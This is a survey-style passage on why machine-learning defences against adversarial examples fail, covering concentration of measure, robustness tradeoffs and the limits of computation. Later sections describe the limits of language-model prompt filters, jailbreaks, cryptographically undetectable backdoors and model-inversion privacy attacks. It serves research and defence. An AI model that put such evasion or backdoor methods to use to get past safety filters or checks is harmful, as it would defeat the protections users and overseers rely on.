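Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, designed a task with known geometry, in which a classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres a point is on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million random points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then used PGD to search for errors, keeping each point on its own sphere so that its true class could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest errors they found were on average 0.18 away from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

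To see how errors can be rare yet close to most points, suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere, with all its errors in a round cap at the north pole. On a three-dimensional globe of radius 1, this cap extends 11 degrees from the pole, and a point on the equator is about 1.27 away from it. In 500 dimensions, a point's height above the equator is one of 500 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so it is typically about $1/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.045$. Almost the whole surface is therefore close to the equator. The cap has to extend down to a height of about 0.104 to contain 1% of the surface, so the average point is only about that far from an error.

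A cap is the arrangement that keeps errors furthest from the average point. For an error rate $\mu$ in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises this limit only from 0.10 to 0.21.

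The theorem applies to every classifier except one that makes no errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited data, it learned to separate the spheres perfectly. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but its boundary was wrong in most directions. When they started it from a perfect solution and trained it as usual, adversarial examples reappeared, because training lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for this task from a modest amount of data.

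### Beyond the sphere

The sphere is an example of concentration of measure, in which every region that contains a noticeable share of the data is close to almost all the rest. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that in any such space, a classifier with an error rate of, say, 1% has an error close to almost every input. Expanding the error region by a short distance makes it cover half the data, and a second short expansion makes it cover nearly all of it.

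If an input consists of $n$ independent features, an attacker needs to change only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of them. According to *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), an attacker can also find these changes in polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the input. The assumption of independence does not hold for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

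Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, studied images directly, as points in a cube with one dimension for each pixel value, from 0 to 1. They consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of an image with a different label, with a probability of at least

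$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

$U$ is the highest density of the class and equals 1 if the class's images are spread evenly over the cube. With $U = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the probability is at least 99.97%. The bound holds even for a perfect classifier, because the altered image counts as an adversarial example even if its true class has changed.

The result depends heavily on $U$. If every pixel value in a class of CIFAR-10 images were confined to half its range, the density would be $2^{3072}$, and the formula would guarantee nothing until $\epsilon$ reached about 18, compared with the Euclidean budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, so nobody can calculate the true limit for those images.

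The cube offers even less of a guarantee for the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget. Suppose a classifier misclassifies exactly the images whose first pixel value is below 0.5, which make up half of the cube. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can reach this region only from images whose first value is below about 0.531, so the vulnerable share rises from 50% to just 53%, however many other pixels there are.

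More pixels do not necessarily make robust classification harder. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging MNIST digits by repeating each pixel leaves the best possible robustness unchanged if the attacker's Euclidean budget grows in proportion. They also found that CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable than classifiers for enlarged MNIST, although the two datasets had about the same number of dimensions. They attribute this to the greater variety of photographs, which probably gives each class a lower peak density.

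### How concentrated image data are

Concentration can explain the failures of image classifiers only if image data are concentrated enough. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST by looking for a set of images that contained 1% of the data but was far from the rest. They found one at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average, so the geometry of the data did not force the network's errors to be that close.

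*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) developed a general way to estimate concentration from samples. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) improved the estimates by searching among regions with a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10, this search found a region containing about 5.2% of the images. Adding every image within 8/255 of that region raised the share to only 6.3%. A classifier that was wrong exactly on the original region would have a robust accuracy of 93.7%, about 20 percentage points above the RobustBench record. By this measure, concentration accounts for very little of the vulnerability of today's classifiers.

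Prescott and colleagues do not claim that anyone could learn such a classifier. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, add that its errors would be in an implausible place, because the region with the slowest growth may be far from any boundary between classes, where an ordinary classifier would have no trouble. Using many people's labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, they found that leading classifiers tend to make errors on ambiguous images. When they considered only similarly ambiguous error regions, the estimated limit on robust accuracy was much lower. This weakens the claim that 93.7% is attainable, but it also suggests that the cause is ambiguous images rather than concentration.

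*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a task can have a robust classifier only if at least one class is localised, meaning that most of its data lies in a very small part of the input space. Natural images plausibly meet this condition, since random pixels almost never look like a photograph.

### Untrained convolutional networks

Other proofs assume nothing about the data but require the network's weights to be random. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) considers an untrained network that outputs the sign of a single score. Its first layer is convolutional, with weights whose distribution does not change under rotation. Reversing the sign of an input reverses the sign of the score.

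The score is positive for half of the inputs that an attacker could obtain by rotating a given one, and negative for the other half. In many dimensions, almost every input is a short distance from both halves. This is very likely true of the given input too, because rotating it has the same effect as drawing different random weights. The theorem also covers networks with an ordinary fully connected first layer. For such a network with 10,000 input values, there is at least a 91% chance that some change of 10% of the input's length will reverse the answer. A second theorem covers convolutional networks with ReLU units and a fixed number of layers.

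For convolutional networks, the guarantee depends on the number of channels, or values at each position of the input. A colour image has only three, so the theorem guarantees little about small changes to its pixels. It also does not describe how to find the harmful change, although Daniely notes that others have proved that a single gradient step finds one in random fully connected networks. These results show that a network can be vulnerable before it has learned any features, but not whether training removes that vulnerability or replaces it with another kind.

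### The number of examples

Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it may take more data than learning an ordinary one. Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for a simple task in which each class is a cloud of points around its own centre.

Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) times a fixed sign, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use a single training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. On new inputs of class +1, its score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, and their magnitudes add up to about 40,700, so an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can lower the score by about 20,300, which makes it negative.

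Averaging more training examples reduces the noise in the weights. With 100 examples, their magnitudes add up to only about 10,100, and the attacker can lower the score by about 5,000. The classifier then classifies nearly every attacked input correctly.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs more examples to achieve robustness on tasks of this kind, and that the number grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. This result is consistent with the heavy use of synthetic images by the top entries on RobustBench. However, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data, which suggests that a shortage of data is not the only obstacle.

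### The cost in clean accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that on some tasks a classifier cannot be both highly accurate and robust. They used the kind of task that Tramèr and Boneh later adapted, with one strong feature and many weak ones. If the strong feature matches the label with probability $p$, a classifier with an error rate of $\delta$ on clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most

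$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

Suppose the strong feature in the earlier example with 10,000 weak features is right 95% of the time. The most accurate classifier combines all the features and is right on 99.2% of clean inputs. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.04 lowers its accuracy to about 10%, within the theorem's limit of about 15%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

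This seems to contradict the concentration theorems, in which fewer errors allow more robustness, but Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues explain that the two results define an error differently. Tsipras and colleagues compare the model's answer with the label of the original input, while the concentration results compare it with the true label of the altered input. The definitions agree when the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged, but in the task with weak features, the altered input looks more like the other class.

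*VanillaBench* compares the robust classifiers on RobustBench with ordinary ones to measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy in practice. The table includes only robust classifiers whose exact architecture also has a published accuracy without adversarial training. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in a hundred classes.

| Task and budget | Robust classifiers compared | Average difference in clean accuracy |
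|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |

The robust and ordinary networks often had different training data and methods, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. One robust ImageNet classifier had slightly higher clean accuracy than its ordinary counterpart. The table therefore shows how much clean accuracy is lost with current methods, and the cause could be a shortage of data rather than an unavoidable conflict like the one Tsipras and colleagues proved.

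### The size of the network

Bubeck and Sellke's "law of robustness", from 2021, links robustness to the number of weights. Suppose a network with $p$ weights fits $n$ training examples of dimension $d$, including some of the random noise in their labels. Under assumptions about the data and the size of the weights, the greatest rate at which its output changes with the input is at least roughly

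$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A network needs only about $n$ weights to fit the labels, but about $nd$ to fit them smoothly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 150 million. Ignoring constants, a network with 1.5 million weights would have a rate of at least 10, while one with 150 million could have a rate of 1.

The figures are only a rough guide, because the theorem assumes concentrated data and because photographs probably have far fewer effective dimensions than pixel values. The law also does not guarantee that a large network will be smooth, and ordinary large networks are vulnerable. But the law helps explain why adversarial training needs large networks.

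### Limits on computation

There may be enough data to identify a robust classifier but no practical way to compute it. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed a task with this property. A simple linear classifier solves it on clean inputs, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to determine a robust classifier. But they proved that no efficient algorithm can find one if it learns from the data only through approximate averages. Many standard training methods, including forms of gradient descent, can be described this way.

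The theorem concerns a specially constructed task, and nobody has proved that image classification is similarly hard. But it does show that even if a robust classifier exists, such as the hypothetical one Prescott and colleagues describe, training may not be able to produce it.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that check a language model's prompts. Under a cryptographic assumption, there are models for which certain harmful prompts can't be told from innocent ones by any filter that runs much faster than the model. The filter may query the model during training but can't see its internal workings. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proof behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses in other systems once looked just as artificial and attackers later exploited them.

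The theorem does not show that every model has such prompts. It also does not cover filters that use the model's internal activations, as part of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ does, or defences such as CaMeL, which restrict what a manipulated model can do.

### Human vision as a counterexample

People recognise objects accurately and do not seem to be fooled by tiny changes. Bubeck and colleagues treat this as evidence that robust classifiers are possible. People do make some errors, so if the geometry of photographs forced every imperfect classifier to have an error next to almost every image, people would have those nearby errors too.

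Nobody knows people's robust accuracy. An attacker can't compute gradients through a person's visual system, so researchers mostly test people on images designed to fool networks. Bartoldson and colleagues' raters made errors even on these images, and they might make more on images designed to fool people.

People also have an advantage because the correct label of a photograph is usually whatever people say it shows. If a small change altered most people's answers, researchers would probably decide it had changed the true class and exclude it from the perturbation set. Human vision is reasonable evidence that robust recognition is possible, but it does not show that a network could learn it from 50,000 labelled images or with a feasible amount of computation.

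### Whether these limits explain attack-specific failure

Most of these theorems concern whether harmful perturbations exist or whether a robust classifier can be learned. A proof that errors must remain can explain why a defence eventually fails, but not why it appears to work at first.

The sphere task explains part of this. Its errors were too rare for random testing to find, but PGD found them close by. The theorem doesn't explain why FGSM misses errors that PGD finds, because it concerns only how many errors there are and how far away they are.

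With too little data, a network should instead resist an attack on its training images but fail against the same attack on new ones. The law of robustness and the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy also do not depend on the method used to search for adversarial examples.

Limits on computation come closer to explaining why defences tend to be attack-specific. If a robust classifier is too hard to find, training may produce one that resists only the attack used to train it. This is speculation, since the theorem doesn't cover what training finds instead. It also fits the best-studied case poorly, because adding a random start was enough to fix one-step training, so a fairly robust classifier was not too hard to find. The result on prompt filters also fits practice poorly, since attackers have bypassed real filters without any cryptography.

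Of these limits, Tramèr and Boneh's theorem about conflicting perturbations most clearly explains how a defence can depend on the set of perturbations it is designed to resist. None of the limits explains why a defence holds only against attackers with limited knowledge, because the errors exist whether or not the attacker can see the model's weights.

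## What a general theory of vulnerability would have to explain

In 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot suggested why nobody could show that a defence would withstand new attacks. An adversarial example is a solution to a non-linear, non-convex optimisation problem. Researchers lack good mathematical tools for describing such solutions, so it is very hard to argue that a defence rules out a whole set of adversarial examples. They added that a model has to give good outputs for every possible input but works well on only a tiny fraction of them.

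Part of this diagnosis is now out of date, because a certified defence has a proof that covers every perturbation in a given set without describing where an attack's search would end. But most defences have no such proof, and no theory predicts which attacks will find a given defence's errors.

Goodfellow and Papernot also considered whether theory had already shown defence to be hopeless. According to the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, no learning algorithm does better on new data than any other when averaged over all possible datasets. They pointed out that the theorem does not apply here, because it relies on making no assumptions about the data, and researchers studying adversarial examples assume that small changes to an input leave its correct class the same.

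### A no-free-lunch theorem for attacked models

In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) surveyed attacks on machine learning, called for a science of its security and privacy, and proved their own no-free-lunch theorem. They start from the fact that standard learning theory guarantees only a low average loss. A classifier can be almost perfect on test data and still be wrong throughout a region where data are rare, and an attacker can choose inputs from that region.

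They describe an attack as a switch from the ordinary distribution of inputs, $D$, to another distribution, $\dot{D}$, that the attacker chooses. Let $L_D(h)$ be the average loss of classifier $h$ on $D$, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the family of classifiers available to the designer, such as all linear ones. The attack is $\alpha$-effective if

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L_{\dot{D}}(h) = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L_D(h) + \alpha.$$

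Even a classifier chosen specially for the attacked inputs then has a loss $\alpha$ higher than the best classifier has on ordinary inputs. If an attacker is present with probability $q$, every classifier in the family has an average loss of

$$(1-q)\,L_D(h) + q\,L_{\dot{D}}(h) \;\geq\; \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} L_D(h') + q\alpha.$$

Suppose the lowest possible error rate is 2% on ordinary inputs and 32% on attacked ones, and that 10% of inputs come from an attacker. No classifier in the family can then have an overall error rate below 5%, however much training data the designer collects.

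Papernot and colleagues show that if a richer family of classifiers lowers the smallest achievable loss by at least $\beta$ on every distribution, some classifier in it beats the bound by $\beta$. If $\beta$ is one percentage point, the error rate in the example could fall below 4%. The advantage disappears if the attacker finds an attack that also works against the richer family, and a richer family needs more data to avoid overfitting. This agrees with the later finding that adversarial training needs large networks and large datasets.

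The theorem follows almost directly from the definition. It gives the cost of an effective attack but not the conditions under which one exists, a question the survey left open. It also doesn't explain why new attacks keep defeating each defence. A network trained on FGSM examples usually classifies new FGSM examples well, so FGSM may not be an effective attack in the theorem's sense. PGD still defeats the network by finding other inputs that it misclassifies after training has finished. Papernot and colleagues treat this situation separately, as a game in which the defender publishes a classifier and the attacker then finds the lowest-cost way to evade it. Computing the defender's best move is NP-hard in general.

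### Six facts

A theory of why defences fail would have to account for at least six facts:

- Tiny changes cause errors on almost every input to an undefended image classifier.
- Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another.
- Robustness to one perturbation set often does not carry over to another.
- Adversarial training makes networks more robust, but progress then stalls well below human performance.
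- Attackers need little knowledge of the target. Labels alone can be enough, and some attacks need no queries.
- Models with discrete inputs, such as spam filters, malware detectors and language models, fail too, although an attacker cannot change a word or an instruction by an arbitrarily small amount.

How often attacks transfer depends heavily on the models. Wang and colleagues measured how similar pairs of classifiers are in which small input changes affect their outputs. The similarity was close to zero when at least one classifier was undefended, and consistently positive when both had adversarial training, even if their architectures differed. Between adversarially trained classifiers, plain PGD transferred about as well as OPS, the strongest purpose-built transfer attack in the comparison.

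Undefended networks can also share errors under a stronger attack. Goodfellow cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which images built to fool four ImageNet networks reduced a fifth network's accuracy to between 0% and 6%. The changes to those images were much larger, with a root mean square of about 17 on the 0–255 pixel scale. A theory therefore has to explain both why attacks can transfer and when they do.

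### Testing the explanations

Gorton and Lewis made a similar list of six observations to test the superposition hypothesis: adversarial examples exist, they transfer between models, adversarial training is difficult, perturbations look like noise, robust networks are easier to interpret, and networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial examples. They think superposition could explain all six. But their list leaves out the dependence on perturbation sets and the failures on discrete inputs, which a theory of defences needs to cover.

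The table below compares the main explanations and theorems with the six facts about defences. "Predicts" means that the fact follows from the account's assumptions, "permits" means that it fits the account but needs a further assumption, and "leaves out" means that the account does not address it. Some of these marks are debatable.

| Account | Tiny changes | Transfer | One perturbation set | Training stalls | Little knowledge | Discrete inputs |
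|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-linearity | Predicts | Predicts | Permits | Permits | Predicts | Permits |
| Boundary tilting | Predicts | Leaves out | Leaves out | Leaves out | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| Non-robust features | Predicts | Predicts | Permits | Permits | Predicts | Permits |
| Inputs off the data manifold | Predicts | Permits | Leaves out | Permits | Permits | Leaves out |
| Superposition | Predicts | Predicts | Leaves out | Permits | Predicts | Permits |
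| High-dimensional perceptual manifolds | Permits | Leaves out | Leaves out | Permits | Leaves out | Permits |
| Concentration of measure | Permits | Leaves out | Leaves out | Leaves out | Leaves out | Permits |
| Conflict between perturbations | Leaves out | Leaves out | Predicts | Permits | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| Too little training data | Permits | Leaves out | Leaves out | Predicts | Leaves out | Leaves out |
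| Limits on computation | Permits | Leaves out | Leaves out | Permits | Leaves out | Permits |

The columns for transfer and little knowledge are nearly the same because, when attacks transfer, an attacker who knows little about a model can use a substitute. Perceptual manifolds and concentration of measure are compatible with tiny changes, but neither has been shown to bring errors close enough to real images to explain the usual attacks. No account predicts the failures on discrete inputs. Near-linearity explains why adding a few keywords defeats a linear spam filter, but nobody has shown that it explains why rewording a request defeats a language model. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that language models probably accept exponentially many meaningless strings as contexts for any given next word, but they have not tested this.

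The tasks with one strong feature and many weak ones probably come closest to a general theory. The weak features explain why tiny changes to an input can fool a classifier and why attacks transfer. The strong feature explains why a classifier that does not use the weak ones is vulnerable to a different kind of change. These tasks reproduce much of the pattern in a few lines of mathematics, but their data are far simpler than photographs or text.

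Even this account does not explain why a defence seems to work at first. That depends on the attacker's search as well as on the model's errors. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, separates the two. For each input $x$, Huang defines $\phi(x)$ as the smallest perturbation that takes $x$ to the decision boundary by an allowed path. The vulnerable share of the data at budget $\delta$ is then

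$$\mu\left(\{x : \phi(x) \leq \delta\}\right),$$

where $\mu$ measures how much of the data a set contains. Whether a particular attack can reach the boundary with the information it gets from the model is a separate question.

The earlier classifier switches from "airplane" to "cat" at 0.5, so for an input of 0.45, $\phi$ is 0.05 whether the classifier returns a smooth probability or only a label. A gradient attack reaches the boundary in the smooth version but does not move in the label-only version. Masking the gradient therefore changes the search but not the share of vulnerable inputs. Huang describes the theory as structural rather than algorithmic. It takes the data distribution, the allowed paths and the measure of perturbation size as given, so it does not determine which changes should count.

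### Which changes should count

A perturbation set should contain only changes that keep the correct answer the same, but no simple measure of distance reliably identifies such changes. Goodfellow illustrates this with MNIST digits by comparing the distance between the closest images of different digits with the size of random noise that leaves a 4 easy to recognise. He excludes 1s because many of them look like 7s.

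| Measure of change | Closest images of different digits | Harmless noise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 63 | 784 |
| Total change ($\ell_1$) | 19.9 | 116.0 |
| Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) | 2.83 | 4.8 |
| Largest change to one pixel ($\ell_\infty$) | 0.76 | 0.3 |

Under the first three measures, a limit loose enough to allow the noise also allows one digit to turn into another. Only the $\ell_\infty$ limit can allow the noise and still rule out the change of digit. Goodfellow notes that the first two measures do better on other examples, and that the choice depends on the application. He also rejects the common idea that perturbations should be imperceptible, because researchers would ideally test a model on every possible input.

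Researchers also disagree about who decides the correct label. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that fools the model but that a person would still classify correctly. Goodfellow prefers an absolute standard of correct behaviour, because people make mistakes and see optical illusions, though he accepts that human labels may be the best available approximation for photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues had to rely on four raters to decide which altered images were still valid.

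Other tasks need different rules for what counts as an adversarial example. An altered malicious program counts if it still does its damage, which a tester can check by running it. For jailbreaks, there is no original answer to preserve, and people disagree about which outputs are harmful. A general theory could leave the rule to each application, but its predictions would then be only as good as that rule.

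Another option is to drop the perturbation set. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove that their classifier makes few errors on arbitrary test inputs, even those chosen by an attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge, and rejects few ordinary inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains that this guarantee requires a classifier that can abstain and a learning algorithm that sees the unlabelled test inputs along with the training data. The classifier must be able to abstain because training inputs that all lie between 0 and 1, for example, may reveal nothing about the correct answer at 5.

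Letting the learner see the test inputs first reverses the usual order, because the attacker has to commit to them before the classifier is final. Few deployed systems can wait for their test inputs before finalising the classifier. The guarantee also limits how often the classifier rejects ordinary inputs but not altered ones, so it may leave an altered stop sign unlabelled. The guarantee covers families of classifiers with limited flexibility, which makes it hard to apply usefully to deep networks.

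### Poisoning, backdoors and privacy

Attackers can also alter the training data so that the model learns the wrong behaviour, which is called data poisoning. The survey's idea of a changed distribution covers this case too, because the model is trained on one distribution and then used on another. Papernot and colleagues note that the share of training data the attacker modifies measures the size of a poisoning attack, whereas an attack on a finished model has no such obvious measure.

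A backdoor is a hidden weakness that a malicious trainer builds into a model to exploit later. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can backdoor any model so that nobody can detect the backdoor by querying it. For certain learning methods, even someone with the weights and training data cannot detect it. Explanations based on what honest training produces do not cover such weaknesses. A valid robustness certificate would still hold, because it covers every input change in a specified set, regardless of how the model was trained. Without a certificate, testing and inspection may not show whether a model is safe.

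Two studies from 2026 connect adversarial examples to privacy attacks, which extract information from a model instead of making it err. Both concern model inversion, in which an attacker who has a face-recognition network's weights tries to reconstruct the faces of the people the network learned to recognise. Both studies measure the attack's success by how many reconstructions a separate classifier can match to the right person.

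Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, found that for three privacy defences, leakage rose almost linearly with robust accuracy, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. They attribute this to non-robust features, which help to identify a person but mean nothing to a human viewer. To test this explanation, they reversed adversarial training so that a network relied more on such features, and the share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%.

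A follow-up by the same group supports part of this account. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) report that a network with this reversed training classified 94.1% of test faces correctly, compared with 94.3% for an undefended network. Predictive patterns that people can't see therefore seem to be enough for high accuracy, as the non-robust-features hypothesis implies.

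The follow-up also found that researchers had tested most privacy defences against one fixed attack with standard settings, which is a familiar problem. When Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss function and made its steps ten times larger, successful reconstructions rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against NegLS, a defence that suppresses the attacker's gradients, and from 40.1% to 87.3% against another defence, Trap-MID. The rate against Trap-MID was higher than the original attack had achieved against an undefended network.

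Smith and colleagues then tested whether robustness predicts leakage for defences and training methods that they had not used to fit the relationship. The fit (pseudo-$R^2$) was 0.598 with the standard attack and evaluation. It rose to 0.655 with the stronger attacks, 0.701 with an adversarially trained classifier for evaluation, and 0.740 with both.

The improvement from changing the judge is harder to interpret. On the same reconstructed images, the change raised the measured leakage of one adversarially trained network from 43.0% to 90.1% and lowered that of the undefended network from 82.3% to 46.3%. A judge trained in this way may respond to the features that similarly trained networks use, which would produce part of the relationship. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as ground truth, and their results cover only face classifiers whose weights the attacker has. But if the relationship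 holds generally, making a network more robust exposes more of its training data, and a theory that treats each vulnerability separately would miss this conflict between robustness and privacy.

### Guarantees against unknown attackers

Differential privacy protects training data without any model of the attacker. Papernot and colleagues give the standard definition. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $T$ and $T'$ that differ in one record and any set of outputs $S$,

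$$\Pr[A(T) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(T') \in S] + \delta.$$

Randomised response is a simple example. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever committed a crime. Each person tells the truth with probability one half and otherwise answers "yes" or "no" at random. Someone who has committed a crime says "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who hasn't says it 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$ and $\delta = 0$. The answer can change the odds that a person is guilty by at most a factor of 3, whatever else an attacker knows and however they analyse it. The survey can still estimate the overall crime rate, because the noise averages out over many people.

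This guarantee is possible because the harm is defined exactly, as the influence of one record, so nobody has to judge what the record means. The designer also controls the randomness and can calculate how much is needed. This is hard for neural networks because, for most learning methods, nobody knows how much one record can change the result. Papernot and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty in training private models.

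Goodfellow and Papernot observe that in cryptography, too, the defender seems to have the advantage. The designer chooses the function that the attacker must break, bases it on a problem that experts believe is too hard to compute, and keeps a random key secret. A machine-learning designer instead gets the function from training, and a white-box attacker knows all of it. Cryptographic hardness can even favour the attacker, as in the proof about backdoors, where the malicious trainer designs the model and holds the secret.

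Randomised smoothing applies part of this approach to classifiers, since its proof covers every attack that stays within a stated distance of the original input. But differential privacy only has to limit how much any one record can affect the output, whereas a classifier has to give the right answer, and no formula defines what a photograph shows. Systems such as CaMeL avoid this difficulty because their designers can specify exactly what to forbid, such as sending a private file to someone without permission to read it.
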